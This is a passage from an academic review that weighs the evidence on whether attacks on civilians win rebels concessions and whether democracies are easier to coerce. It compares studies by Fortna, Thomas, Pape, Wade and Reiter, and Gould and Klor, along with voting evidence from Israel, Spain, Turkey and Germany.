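Wood explains the rise by arguing that the disorder caused by attacks on civilians hurts the government more than the rebels. A government needs order to win, while rebels benefit when the state loses control. Killing civilians also shows that the rebels are willing to keep fighting a long and brutal war.

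The inequality for attrition, v < qc/(1−δ), shows how the benefit could reverse. More killing raises c, the cost of the attacks, but it may lower q, the chance that they stop after a concession. Suppose that c rises in proportion to the number of civilians killed each month, x, and that q falls steadily from 1 when x is zero to 0 when x is 800. The pressure to concede is then proportional to

x(1 − x/800),

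which is greatest at 400 deaths a month. This calculation uses invented numbers and isn't Wood and Kathman's own model, but it shows that a government can respond to violence at one level and refuse to bargain at another without changing how it weighs costs.

### Why the results clash

The three studies differ in more than their conclusions.

| | Fortna | Thomas | Wood and Kathman |
|---|---|---|---|
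| Wars | 104 groups worldwide | 106 groups in Africa | More than a hundred insurgencies in Africa |
| Violence | Systematic, high-casualty bombing of public civilian targets | Attacks each month on nonmilitary targets, including officials | Civilians intentionally killed each month |
| Outcome | When and how the war ended | Talks and concessions a month later | Whether the war ended in a settlement |
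| Result | Longer wars and fewer agreements | More talks and concessions | More settlements, up to a point |

Fortna and Thomas could both be right because they measure different outcomes. A group may obtain talks several times and still lose its war. The Tamil Tigers negotiated with the Sri Lankan government in the 1990s and again in the 2000s. Those talks would count as gains in a study like Thomas's, but Fortna records the war as a government victory. Boko Haram received offers to negotiate, but more than a decade later it had no settlement. Governments may also use talks to gain time to prepare another offensive.

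Differences in the outcomes studied can't fully explain the conflicting findings, because Wood and Kathman, like Fortna, studied how wars end, but they found that attacking civilians benefited rebels. Their disagreement with Fortna most likely comes from the choice of region and the kinds of violence counted.

Fortna classes no group in sub-Saharan Africa as having used high-casualty terrorism, while Thomas classes 45 of her 106 African groups as having used terrorism. The groups whose violence hurt their prospects in Fortna's study are therefore almost entirely different from those whose violence helped them in Thomas's.

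Fortna's data contain no examples of high-casualty bombing in sub-Saharan Africa. If African rebels reach agreements more often than rebels elsewhere, perhaps because they face weaker states, they would improve the record of her non-terrorist groups. Statistical controls can adjust for region, but they can't show how such bombing would have worked in sub-Saharan Africa. Thomas expects her own results to hold outside Africa, since African terrorism resembles terrorism elsewhere in its methods and targets. This similarity makes her expectation plausible, but governments elsewhere may still respond differently to similar attacks.

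The studies also count different acts. Civilians, government officials and property are among the most common targets in Thomas's data. Many of these attacks would count as guerrilla violence if we reserved "terrorism" for attacks on ordinary civilians. Attacks on officials may have produced most of the concessions she found. Analysing them separately from attacks on the public would test this.

Her explanation also mostly concerns selective attacks, in which rebels punish people for cooperating with the government. She notes that indiscriminate terrorism can be counterproductive. Fortna studies only indiscriminate terrorism, so to some extent the two studies support different parts of the same account.

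Fortna's study compares rebel groups that bomb civilians with 80 others, many of which kill civilians in other ways. RENAMO, the rebel movement in Mozambique, massacred villagers before it signed a peace agreement in 1992. Because bombing public places wasn't its main method, Fortna doesn't count it as using high-casualty terrorism, and its agreement would improve the record of the groups that didn't use such terrorism. Wood and Kathman count the same killings as violence against civilians, and in their study a settlement that follows them is evidence that such violence can help.

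Abrahms's 2012 study also reached a different conclusion from Thomas's. Thomas points out that he excluded groups fighting protracted civil wars and included attacks across borders, while she counted only domestic ones. A government may respond differently to rebels who control part of its territory than to a group that can bomb its cities but can't hold ground.

Control of territory could affect both the violence and the outcome. Rebels who hold a district have better information about who is helping the army, so they can kill more selectively. They also have more to bargain with. If so, selective killing will appear to produce concessions even when the government is mainly responding to the loss of territory. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) works towards a single model of battles and violence against civilians that combines bargaining with territorial control. Researchers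 would also need monthly data on who held each place to separate these effects in real wars.

### Rebels who spare civilians

Rebels who attack civilians may lose foreign support. In *Rebel Groups, International Humanitarian Law, and Civil War Outcomes*, Stanton (2020) studied all civil wars from 1989 to 2010 and found that rebels who respected the legal ban on attacking civilians were more likely to obtain a favourable outcome when the government they fought was abusing civilians.

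Her explanation is that these rebels could ask Western governments and international organisations for diplomatic support by contrasting their own conduct with the government's. She found that when rebels showed restraint, these outsiders were more likely to put coercive diplomatic pressure on a government that committed atrocities against civilians. A group that bombs a market can no longer draw this contrast. Its poor results might come from losing foreign support, even if the bombing did not make the government less willing to concede.

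Restraint may not have caused all of this success. Groups that already have the sympathy of foreign governments have more reason to spare civilians, because they could lose that sympathy. Leaders who can stop their fighters from killing civilians may also be better at running a war or keeping an agreement. The explanation depends on Western governments' interest in such conflicts after the Cold War, so restraint may help less where those governments have little influence or support the other side.

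Kalin, Pearson and Olson Lounsbery, in *Reputation and Restraint*, found that how much a rebel group loses by killing civilians may depend on its political standing. They studied 88 pairings of a government and a rebel group from 1980 to 2011. All the groups had used terrorism, as the study's data defined it. They killed an average of 49 civilians a year, and the highest figure was 1,028.

Groups with links to a political party were more likely to hold talks, but this advantage shrank as they killed more civilians. Among groups that killed hardly any civilians, those with such links had about four times the odds of talks in the following year. Calculated from the study's coefficients, the advantage falls to about 25% at 49 deaths a year and disappears at about 100. This is much lower than the turning point of 400 deaths a month that Wood and Kathman found.

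Among groups without a party link, talks became more likely as civilian deaths rose, as Thomas would expect. But this result isn't statistically significant, and only about a fifth of the observations concern such groups. It could mean that violence gets a government's attention when a group has no other way to get it, while a group the government might already accept as a negotiating partner has more to lose.

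Groups that provided schools, health care or other public services also had more talks with governments, regardless of how many civilians they killed. These groups killed about 64 civilians a year on average, twice as many as groups that didn't provide services. Governments might be responding to the organisation and local support that such services require. Kalin and colleagues give the MILF as an example of combining services with restraint. It ran courts and community policing in areas it controlled, and mainly attacked security forces before its 2014 agreement with the Philippine government.

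## Whether democracies are easier to coerce

The gains a group makes by killing civilians may depend on the government it fights as well as on the group itself. The common belief that democracies are the easiest governments to coerce combines three claims: that they suffer more attacks, that they concede more when attacked, and that they do worse against armed groups in the long run. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a democracy might suffer many attacks because its newspapers report them and its police can't detain people at will, yet still concede nothing.

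### Reasons to give in and reasons to hold out

Pape gives three reasons why groups might prefer to attack democracies. People often think that democratic publics won't tolerate losses and can make their governments change course. Almost any state could retaliate by massacring the group's community, but democracies are less likely to do so. Finally, attacks may be harder to organise or publicise in a police state. Pape has doubts about this last reason, because weak dictatorships weren't targets either. He accepts that there is little evidence that democracies are easier to coerce, but his argument requires only that the attackers think they are.

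In *Does Democracy Matter?*, Wade and Reiter (2007) review other arguments on both sides. A free press attracts groups that want publicity, and legal protections limit what the police can do. But people who can vote and organise have less need for violence. They may also be more willing to help the police if they see the government as legitimate, and an angry public can punish a leader who gives in.

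A government holds out when pV > C. Some of these effects make a democracy more likely to concede, since voters who dislike losses raise C, the cost of fighting on, and restraint in retaliation may lower p, the chance of winning. Others make it more likely to hold out, since tips to the police raise p, and a leader who would lose office by conceding has more at stake, which raises V. Evidence is needed to tell which effects are larger.

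### The governments that suicide attackers chose

Every suicide campaign Pape found between 1980 and 2001 targeted a state he considered a democracy. The targets were the United States, France, Israel, India, Sri Lanka, Turkey and Russia. He counted a state as a democracy if it elected its chief executive and legislature, had more than one party and had transferred power peacefully at least once. He dates democracy in Sri Lanka from 1950, in Turkey from 1983 and in Russia from 1993.

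Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed these three countries as only "partly free" at the time of the attacks. Pape responds that terrorism itself lowers a country's rating. That is reasonable for Sri Lanka, which was fighting a civil war, but the classification matters a great deal because the three countries were the targets of six of the sixteen campaigns. A stricter definition of democracy would leave ten campaigns against democracies.

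Pape also compares the Kurds of Turkey with those of Iraq. Iraq treated its Kurds much more brutally, but Kurdish groups used suicide attacks only against Turkey. However, different organisations led the Kurds in the two countries. The Iraqi Kurds had also governed much of their own territory since 1991, so they had less reason to attack Baghdad when the PKK was sending suicide bombers against Turkey.

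### What a list of attacks leaves out

Ashworth and colleagues objected to Pape's reliance on a list of suicide attacks in his argument about foreign occupation, which he considers the main cause of such attacks. Their objection applies equally to democracy. In an invented example, 18 of the 20 groups that use suicide attacks are fighting democracies.

| | Groups that use suicide attacks | Groups that don't |
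|---|---|---|
| Fighting a democracy | 18 | 162 |
| Fighting an autocracy | 2 | 18 |

One in ten of the groups fighting democracies uses suicide attacks, as does one in ten of those fighting autocracies. Democracies dominate the middle column only because most of the groups are fighting democracies, so that column alone can't show whether democracy attracts suicide attacks. If the last column read 18 and 198, the rates would be 50 percent against democracies and 1 percent against autocracies. If it read 882 and 2, they would be 2 percent and 50 percent.

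Pape's data fit almost any relationship between suicide attacks and the aim of ending an occupation, including a strongly negative one. Ashworth and colleagues calculated the possible range for how much more likely attackers are to use suicide attacks when they are trying to end an occupation than when they have other aims. Of the 188 suicide attacks, 178 were aimed at ending an occupation, but Pape had not classified the other 3,967 terrorist incidents of the period by motive. If all of those were also about occupation, the difference in probability would be −0.957. If none were, Ashworth and colleagues put it at 0.944, though their own assumptions give 0.997, which makes the range wider.

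Pape replied that he had collected every suicide attack and that nobody could sensibly ask him to study every occasion when someone might have carried one out. He also argued that occupation is necessary but not sufficient for suicide terrorism. In a letter to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, he wrote that if occupation were a coin flip, his result would occur less than once in 55,000 trials.

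In their rejoinder, Ashworth and colleagues imagine a medical examiner who uses the same calculation to show that water is dangerous, because all 16 people who died in the past week drank it. The odds depend on how common the supposed cause is among people who didn't die or, in the case of suicide terrorism, among conflicts without suicide attacks.

A similar calculation for democracy gives a result that chance could explain much more easily. Wade and Reiter report that free and partly free states each make up about a third of their data, and Pape's democracies come from both categories. If the seven disputes that led to suicide campaigns had involved states picked at random, the chance that all seven would be free or partly free would be about (2/3)⁷, or 6 percent.

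New cases can also show that a seemingly necessary condition isn't necessary. Ashworth and colleagues note that, on Pape's data, anyone studying suicide attacks in 1986 would have concluded that only Shiite extremists carried them out. The Tamil Tigers, a secular group, began using them in 1987.

Pape's later book partly answers the criticism by including cases without suicide attacks. But according to Wade and Reiter, all 58 of the book's occupations were by democracies, so the book can't show whether dictatorships would have suffered fewer attacks. It also leaves out Italy, which in 1982 sent as many troops to Lebanon as the United States but faced no suicide campaign.

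### Attacks across all kinds of government

Wade and Reiter made the missing comparison by examining every country in every year from 1980 to 2003, including countries that had no attacks. They combined Pape's list of suicide attacks with another list, for a total of 443 attacks.

| Freedom House rating | Attacks on the state or its interests | Attacks on its territory |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 241 | 174 |
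| Partly free | 130 | 204 |
| Not free | 10 | 65 |
| Target unknown | 62 | – |

These totals seem to support Pape, since only 3 percent of the attacks with a known target were against unfree states. But a few conflicts account for most of the attacks. Israel and Sri Lanka were the targets of 151 of the 188 attacks in Pape's original list, so features of their particular wars could easily be mistaken for an effect of democracy.

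After accounting for population, past attacks and several other conditions, Wade and Reiter found that regime type was generally unrelated to suicide terrorism. The main exception was that free and partly free states with more religious minorities suffered more attacks. In a free country, having four such minorities instead of one raised the chance of becoming a target in a given year from 0.35 to 0.59 percent. Population mattered much more, with a rise from 0.46 percent for an average country to 2.98 percent for a very large one. A Muslim majority raised the chance from 0.37 to about 1.1 percent. (The article prints 10.7 percent, but this doesn't match its own coefficient.)

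Wade and Reiter may have underestimated democracy's effect by adjusting for past attacks. If democracy attracted the first attacks and these led to more, the adjustment would remove part of that effect. But censorship may conceal attacks in dictatorships, which would make democracies seem to suffer relatively more of them. Wade and Reiter found little difference despite this possible bias.

After 2003, the pattern became much harder to defend. Moghadam's total of 1,270 suicide attacks up to 2007 suggests that most took place in the four years after Wade and Reiter's data end. Many were in Iraq and Afghanistan, which fits Pape's theory, because American and allied troops were in both countries. In *Suicide Terrorism and Democracy*, Pape (2006) still held that nearly all campaigns aimed to make a democracy withdraw its forces. But many of the bombers killed local police or worshippers from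 another branch of Islam, which put pressure on a foreign democracy only indirectly, if at all.

Pakistan is a clearer exception. Ashworth and colleagues counted 50 suicide attacks there between July 2003 and their 2008 rejoinder, and a general, Pervez Musharraf, ruled the country for most of that time. In Syria, suicide bombers began attacking Bashar al-Assad's dictatorship at the end of 2011, well before American forces entered the war. Suicide campaigns therefore don't target only democracies, although some groups may still prefer to attack democracies.

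Results for terrorism in general are mixed. *Autocracies and Terrorism* notes that most research has found more terrorism in democracies than in autocracies. Its own study of 161 countries from 1970 to 2006, however, finds that single-party regimes consistently suffer less than other types of regime. *Fighting Terrorism*, in the Journal of Democracy, finds that reasonably high-quality democracies suffer fewer attacks and deaths than other regimes. These findings may be compatible, because *Fighting Terrorism* covers more recent years, including the wars in Iraq and Syria, and excludes weak democracies.

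### Whether democracies concede more

Even if groups did attack democracies more often, this wouldn't show that democracies give in. Pape's success rate can't show whether democracies are easier to coerce, because he has no campaigns against dictatorships to compare. The three successes in Abrahms's 2006 study were also against elected governments, but we can't say whether such governments were easier to coerce without knowing how many attempts against them failed.

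Abrahms (2007) argues in *Why Democracies Make Superior Counterterrorists* that democracies resist coercion better than other states. He disputes the common view that civil liberties and a low tolerance for losses make democracies vulnerable.

But a democracy may concede less to terrorists without being more determined to resist them. If it has already given a minority its own schools and parliament, it has fewer easy concessions left to offer. It may also make concessions for reasons unrelated to violence. Spain gave the Basque Country autonomy in 1979, when ETA was killing more people than it ever had under the dictator Francisco Franco. It also gave Catalonia autonomy that year, although Catalonia had seen much less terrorism. A researcher looking only at the Basque case might wrongly attribute Basque autonomy entirely to ETA.

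In her civil-war study, Fortna concluded that terrorism may be less ineffective against democracies than against other governments, but that groups using it still don't win. Terrorism could do less damage to a group's chances against democracies even if democracies made agreements with terrorist groups less often than autocracies did. Suppose that 20 percent of ordinary rebels and 5 percent of terrorist rebels obtain a peace agreement from autocracies, while 8 and 4 percent obtain one from democracies. Terrorism then cuts a group's chances by three-quarters against autocracies and by half against democracies.

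### How repression changes the long run

A government can refuse every demand and still fail to end a campaign. In *Repression Hurts*, Daxecker and Hess (2012) studied how long terrorist groups lasted between 1976 and 2006 and how their campaigns ended. They rated repression on a five-point scale, from a secure rule of law to state terror against the whole population.

Repression was associated with longer campaigns and a lower chance of government success in democracies, but with shorter campaigns and more government successes in autocracies. Daxecker and Hess attribute the difference to backlash in democracies and deterrence in autocracies. Democratic police depend heavily on volunteered information, and harsh measures can make people less willing to provide it. The finding also fits the theory of provocation, in which a group benefits when the government overreacts.

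Severe repression is fairly common in elected governments. About 30 percent of the democracies in the data scored 4 or higher, a level at which murder, disappearances and torture are part of ordinary life. The association between repression and longer campaigns therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual cases. But the scale measures how a state treats its whole population, not how it treats a particular group and its supporters. Long campaigns may also make democracies more repressive, which would produce the same association even if repression did not prolong campaigns.

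A bad outcome for the government is rarely a victory for the group. Only 6.6 percent of the groups that ended had won. Democracies also don't seem to lose more guerrilla wars. In insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, they were no more likely to lose than comparable autocracies, and their wars were no shorter.

### Distant commitments and home territory

Democracies may look easy to coerce because they often have troops in places they could leave without much harm to themselves. In *Democracy, Foreign Policy, and Terrorism*, Savun and Phillips argue that a state's foreign policy, rather than its regime type, attracts terrorism from abroad. Pape's sixteen campaigns suggest that location may also affect concessions. The table includes what happened after 2001 and counts partial concessions and talks as movement towards the group's demands.

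| What the government was defending | Campaigns | Government moved towards the demands | Troops left some or all of the territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distant military presence | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neighbouring or occupied land | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Land it regarded as its own | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Both cases of movement in the last row were the failed talks with the Tamil Tigers. Pape classes every target as a democracy, so his classification can't explain why the rows differ. A finer classification might, because all six campaigns against the partly free states of Sri Lanka, Turkey and Russia are in the last row. India, which kept its part of Kashmir, was the only free state defending land it regarded as its own. One such case is too few to separate the effect of freedom from that of location.

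Other conflicts suggest that the location of the disputed territory matters more than whether the government is democratic. Britain kept Northern Ireland, and democratic Spain kept the Basque Country, through decades of attacks by the IRA and ETA. The Soviet Union, a dictatorship, left Afghanistan after a guerrilla war. Portugal fits this pattern less well, since its dictatorship fought to keep its African colonies from 1961 until army officers overthrew it in 1974.

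Elections may therefore matter most when the stakes are low. Voters have little reason to accept deaths for a distant place they don't care about, and a dictator can ignore their objections more easily than an elected government can. If this is right, democracies should leave minor foreign commitments sooner than dictatorships do, but defend their own territory just as stubbornly.

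## How attacks change votes and views on territory

Attacks on civilians put pressure on an elected government mainly through its voters. If terrorism coerces democracies, people who live through attacks should become more willing to give the attackers what they demand, or at least to vote for politicians who would. Researchers have looked for these changes most often in Israel, where attacks have been frequent and the left and right differ mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians.

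### Isolating the effect of an attack

Attackers prefer large cities, where people vote differently anyway, so comparing towns that were attacked with towns that weren't would be misleading. Researchers instead look for natural experiments, in which exposure to attacks varies almost at random even though nobody assigned it.

Studies of how attacks change votes usually follow the same places through several elections. Suppose that the right-wing vote rises from 50 to 57 percent in a town that suffers an attack and from 44 to 47 percent in one that doesn't. The second town's rise of 3 points is an estimate of how much the vote would have risen in the first without the attack, so the attack's estimated effect is the remaining 4 points. It doesn't matter that the first town was more right-wing to begin with. The estimate is wrong, however, if the vote would have changed by different amounts in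 the two towns anyway, or if the attackers chose the first one because its politics were changing.

This method removes anything that affected the whole country equally. If a bombing in Jerusalem shifted every Israeli's views by the same amount, the estimated effect would be zero. These studies therefore measure how much more an attack affects people who live near it than people farther away, and they can't measure its total effect on the country.

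### More votes for the right in Israel

Berrebi and Klor (2008), in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?*, compared Israeli localities across elections. They found that an attack in a locality within three months of an election raised the right bloc's share of the combined right and left vote there by 1.35 percentage points. A nationwide shift of this size would move one or two of the Knesset's 120 seats, which can decide who governs when the blocs are nearly equal.

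The main threat to this result is reverse causality, in which voters' preferences affect where and when groups attack. For example, a group might attack a town because it expected the town to swing to the right. *Comment on Claude Berrebi and Esteban F. Klor (2008)* discusses how Berrebi and Klor handled this possibility and suggests improvements.

As the range of rockets fired from the Gaza Strip increased after 2001, more Israeli towns came under threat simply because of their distance from Gaza. Getmansky and Zeitzoff (2014), in *Terrorism and voting*, compared towns inside and outside the range and found that the right-wing vote was 2 to 6 percentage points higher inside it. Those firing the rockets had much less choice about which towns came into range than bombers have about which city to enter. But the towns nearest Gaza might also have moved to the right for other reasons, such as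 a change in who lived there.

Getmansky and Zeitzoff concluded that the threat of rocket fire alone changes votes, but Elster (2019), in *Rockets and votes*, attributes the change to actual rocket fire. She measured the severity of rocket fire between 1999 and 2015 by the number of claims for property damage. A thousand more claims in a locality raised the right's vote share by about 4 points. Recent attacks and a locality's first exposure had stronger effects. Higher right-wing voting within rocket range fits both explanations, since that is where the rockets land. Data from towns within range that no rocket has hit could settle the disagreement.

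Judged only by its effect on votes, terrorism seems to harm the cause of Palestinian groups that want territory, because it helps the Israeli parties least willing to give any up.

### Willingness to give up territory

Gould and Klor (2010), in *Does Terrorism Work?*, argue that votes are a poor guide to what people want, because parties change their positions too. Their main analysis uses surveys of about 6,100 Jewish Israelis living outside the West Bank and Gaza, taken before the six elections from 1988 to 2006. They counted the civilians killed in attacks in each of 18 subdistricts in the year before each election.

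When they assumed that every additional death has the same effect, they found no clear effect on willingness to give up territory. They then allowed the effect to change as deaths increased. If d is the number of deaths per 1,000 residents, their main estimate of the change in the share of people willing to concede territory is

3.648d − 34.683d².

The first term pushes opinion towards concessions, and the second pushes it back as deaths mount. For a subdistrict of 500,000 people, the formula gives these results:

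| Deaths in the past year | Deaths per 1,000 residents | Change in the share willing to give up territory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | +3.3 points |
| 10 | 0.02 | +5.9 points |
| 25 | 0.05 | +9.6 points |
| 40 | 0.08 | +7.0 points |
| 55 | 0.11 | −1.8 points |

Willingness to concede territory peaks at about 0.053 deaths per 1,000 people and falls back to its starting level at about 0.105. Gould and Klor estimate that attacks before the 2003 election made the median respondent 4.2 percentage points more likely to support concessions. For comparison, religious observance lowered support by about 22 points.

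Their explanation for the curve fits the attrition inequality, since heavier attacks make refusing the group's demands more harmful but may also persuade people that the group is too extreme to satisfy. They also mention a simpler possibility, that people become less shocked by attacks. Surveys like these can't distinguish between the two explanations, but experiments with invented attacks can test what people infer about the attackers' aims.

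There is little evidence of an actual reversal. Only 7 of the 102 combinations of subdistrict and election year passed the curve's peak, six of them in 2003. The estimated total effect was negative only in Jerusalem in 2003, and only by about 2 points. Gould and Klor mostly interpret the curve as a declining effect. A curve that levelled off without falling might fit most of these places just as well.

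### How sturdy the result is

Gould and Klor checked whether groups chose targets according to local politics. Political views in a subdistrict did not predict the number of deaths there before the next election, and changes in deaths were not associated with changes in the local population's size or make-up. These results make reverse causality less likely, but the test on political views had at most 87 observations and could have missed a moderate relationship. The curve also remained when Gould and Klor left out Jerusalem and Tel Aviv.

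More worryingly, the result depends heavily on one election. Of the 384 deaths in the years before the six elections, 275 came before the 2003 vote. The wording of the question also changed. In 1988 and 1992, respondents chose among three futures for the West Bank and Gaza, while later surveys used a seven-point scale and then a four-point one. The curve is still clear in the 2003 and 2006 surveys alone, which asked the question in the same way. It is much weaker when all the surveys from 1996 on are included, and a joint test of its two terms then gives a p-value of 0.16, well above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

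The effect may also fade. When Gould and Klor counted deaths since the previous election instead of those in the past year, their estimates were much smaller. Gould and Klor suggest that an attack may eventually affect people everywhere about equally, in which case their method would no longer detect its effect. If views near the attack instead return to normal, a group would have to keep killing people to maintain pressure on the government.

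The national figures from the same surveys are harder to interpret.

| | 1988 | 1999 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed in the year before the election | 6 | 2 | 275 | 19 |
| Willing to give up territory | 40% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Accept a Palestinian state | 26% | 55% | 49% | 67% |
| Describe themselves as right-wing | 50% | 39% | 52% | 41% |
| Intend to vote for the right bloc | 53% | 38% | 46% | 33% |

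Between 1999 and 2003, a period that includes the start of the second intifada, Israelis became more willing to give up territory but less willing to accept a Palestinian state. They also moved sharply to the right in their votes and in how they described themselves. Three years later, after a period with far fewer deaths, support for a Palestinian state was higher than it had been before the uprising. Depending on the measure and years chosen, these figures could support the claim that terrorism works or the claim that it backfires. The comparison between places therefore matters, even though it leaves out part of the effect.

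### Voting for the right while favouring concessions

Gould and Klor also found that local deaths raised support for the right bloc. They estimate that a death rate of 0.02 per 1,000 residents raises that support by about 1.4 points, close to Berrebi and Klor's figure. The same death rate raises willingness to give up territory by about 6 points.

Gould and Klor reconcile these results by arguing that the right itself moved left. In 1988, the platform of Likud, the main right-wing party, claimed sovereignty over the West Bank and Gaza and ruled out a Palestinian state. Its 2009 platform offered territorial concessions in return for reliable peace. Gould and Klor think this put Likud to the left of the Labor Party's 1988 position.

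An invented voter shows how this could work. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how much disputed territory each party would give up, the left is at 8 and the right is at 2. The voter wants 6 and prefers the closer party, but she trusts the right more on security. In quiet times, this trust makes the right seem 1 point closer than it is. The left is 2 points away from her and the right seems 3 points away, so she votes for the left.

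After a wave of attacks, the level of concessions she favours rises to 6.5, and her concern about security effectively brings the right 2.5 points closer to her. If the parties stay where they are, the left is 1.5 points away and the right effectively 2, so she still votes for the left. But if the right moves to 4, its effective distance falls to zero and she votes for it, even though she now favours larger concessions than before and the right offers smaller ones than the left.

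The attackers' gain depends on which party would have governed without the attacks. If the right would have won anyway, the government's offer rises from 2 to 4. If the attacks lead voters like this one to replace the left with the right, the offer falls from 8 to 4, and the group gets less even though both the voters and the right-wing party have moved towards its demands.

The evidence for this account has gaps. Voters in the same election choose among the same platforms, so Likud's change can't by itself explain why places with more deaths voted further to the right than others. Attacks must also have made security matter more in those places. There is also little evidence beyond the timing that terrorism caused Likud to change. In the 21 years between the two platforms, Israel also signed the Oslo Accords and carried out several withdrawals. The change didn't last either. In March 2015,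 the Likud prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that there would be no Palestinian state if he won re-election.

Views and votes also shifted mostly in different groups. Willingness to concede rose most among religious and less educated Israelis and those with family origins in Asia or Africa, groups that tend to be on the right. Votes shifted mainly among secular and highly educated Israelis. Gould and Klor interpret this as left-leaning voters joining the right because it had become more moderate. That is plausible, but each survey interviewed different people, so nobody can check whether the same person changed both views and party.

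Their account fits Berrebi and Klor's result well, since the two studies cover much of the same period and the same kind of attacks. It may not fit the rocket studies, which measured votes but not views on territory. Rocket fire continued after Israel withdrew from Gaza in 2005, which gave residents of nearby towns a reason to doubt that giving up land would stop it. They may have voted for the right because they opposed further withdrawals.

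### Madrid, March 2004

On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election in Spain, jihadists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed more than 190 people. The governing People's Party had led most polls. It had supported the invasion of Iraq and sent troops there, although most Spaniards opposed the war. The opposition Socialists won the election by 43 percent to 38. In April, the new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, ordered the about 1,300 Spanish soldiers in Iraq to come home.

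In *Voting after the Bombings*, José Montalvo (2011) compared how votes had changed since the previous election among Spaniards living abroad, who voted before the bombings, and residents of Spain, who voted afterwards. He concluded that the bombings had changed the outcome. This assumes that the two groups' votes would otherwise have changed in the same way, which may not hold exactly because expatriates follow different news and have different concerns. But his conclusion fits the pre-election polls, which pointed to a conservative victory.

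Researchers disagree more about why voters changed their minds. Some voters may have blamed the government for making Spain a target by joining the war. Others may have punished it for insisting that ETA was responsible while evidence of an Islamist plot accumulated. Valentina Bali's *Terror and Elections* (2007) found that the attack brought out people who were otherwise less likely to vote, including young and less educated Spaniards, and persuaded some others to switch to the opposition. Both explanations fit that finding, and they are hard to separate in surveys because voters who opposed the war were probably the most likely to believe that the government was lying.

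Theories of coercion suppose that attacks work through fear of future harm. This attack worked that way if voters wanted to leave Iraq to avoid another bombing. If they were instead punishing the government for dishonesty, it might have stayed in office with the same policy on Iraq had it quickly named the right suspects.

In either case, the bombings changed which party governed, not what either party was willing to do. The Socialists had already promised to withdraw unless the United Nations took charge in Iraq by the end of June. Abrahms did not credit al-Qaeda with the withdrawal, which seems too strict if the attack decided the election. But the deployment was small, distant and unpopular, and the opposition already planned to end it, so few groups will find a government as easy to move. Zapatero also sent more troops to Afghanistan, so the attack did not drive Spain out of the wider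 campaign against al-Qaeda and its allies.

The promise to withdraw did not immediately stop the attacks. On 2 April, after Zapatero had repeated it, a railway worker found another bomb on the high-speed line between Madrid and Seville.

### Turkey, ETA and Germany

Laia Balcells and Gerard Torrats-Espinosa (2018), in *Using a natural experiment to estimate the electoral consequences of terrorist attacks*, studied eight ETA attacks in Spain between 1989 and 1997 that happened while polls were being conducted. People interviewed just after an attack were 4 to 9 percentage points more likely to say they would vote than people interviewed just before it, but no more or less likely to support the governing party. The two groups should be similar because nobody planned the interviews around the attacks. But the study covers only the first days after each attack, and some of the victims were soldiers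 and police.

*Funerals and Elections* (Arzu Kıbrıs, 2011) examines how the deaths of soldiers and police officers fighting the PKK affected voting in Turkey's 1991 and 1995 elections. Places that lost more soldiers and police turned against the governing parties and towards right-wing parties that opposed concessions. Because the victims were from the security forces, this is evidence about a guerrilla campaign. But it suggests that voters can turn to hardliners even when a group spares civilians, so anger at civilian deaths can't be the only reason for a swing to the right.

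*Terrorism and Voting*, a recent paper by Navid Sabet, Marius Liebald and Guido Friebel, compares German municipalities where attacks succeeded with those where they failed. Most of the attackers were right-wing extremists, and many of their targets were migrants. Successful attacks increased the vote share of the Alternative for Germany, a far-right party that opposes immigration, by about 6 percentage points in state elections. Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on luck, which makes this comparison more convincing than one between places with and without attacks.

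Voters swung towards a party that shared some of the attackers' hostility to migrants, but this is doubtful evidence of coercion because the people under threat were mostly migrants, many of whom couldn't vote. Local newspapers covered successful attacks more heavily and used more words connected with Islam and terrorism, so the violence may have drawn attention to immigration without making voters afraid of the attackers.

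Amélie Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (2023) combined the results of about 325 studies, which had more than 400,000 respondents in total. On average, terrorism was associated with more hostility towards outsiders, more conservative views and more support for political leaders. The effects were generally small and varied with the type of violence and the country. People can support their leaders and still favour concessions, and being more conservative is not the same as opposing the surrender of a particular piece of land. The average result therefore agrees with the Israeli voting studies but doesn't rule out Gould and Klor's finding. It also includes many experiments in which people only read about an attack.

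### Israeli opinion after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel, most of them civilians. The American pollster Pew Research Center had for years asked Israelis whether Israel and an independent Palestinian state could coexist peacefully.

| Year of survey | Israelis who thought peaceful coexistence possible |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 50% |
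| 2023, before the attack | 35% |
| 2024 | 26% |
| 2025 | 21% |

The share fell by 15 points in the decade before the attack and by another 14 in the two years after it, a much faster decline. Gallup, another American pollster, found that 61 percent of Israelis supported a Palestinian state alongside Israel in 2012, but only 25 percent did in late 2023. In 2025, nearly two years after the attack, support was still only 27 percent.

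These polls can't isolate the effect of the attack, because the hostage crisis, the war in Gaza and the fighting with Hezbollah and Iran followed it. There is also no unaffected group of Israelis for comparison. The change fits Gould and Klor's idea that very heavy violence hardens opinion, but we can't use their formula to predict it. The attack killed roughly 0.08 civilians per 1,000 Israelis. If we treat the whole country as one subdistrict, the formula predicts a 7-point rise in willingness to give up territory. For the area around Gaza, where the death rate was far above anything in their data, it gives impossible results, such as a 203-point fall in support at 0.3 deaths per 1,000.

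Pew's question also measures something different, because it asked whether peace would follow a concession. Every version of the question Gould and Klor used was about exchanging territory for peace, which assumes that the concession would work. An Israeli might be willing to trade land for peace and still oppose every actual withdrawal because she expects the attacks to continue.

### From opinion to policy

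Gould and Klor's best example of a change in policy is Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005, under a government led by Likud. But Likud's members had voted against the plan in May 2004, and Prime Minister Ariel Sharon went ahead anyway. He left the party in November 2005 to found Kadima, which won the next election. Public support for leaving Gaza probably made the withdrawal easier, but the local differences in opinion that Gould and Klor measured don't show whether Sharon would have kept Israel in Gaza without the attacks. They also acknowledge that peaceful methods might have gained the Palestinians more, and that any political gains may not have been worth the harm to the Palestinian population.

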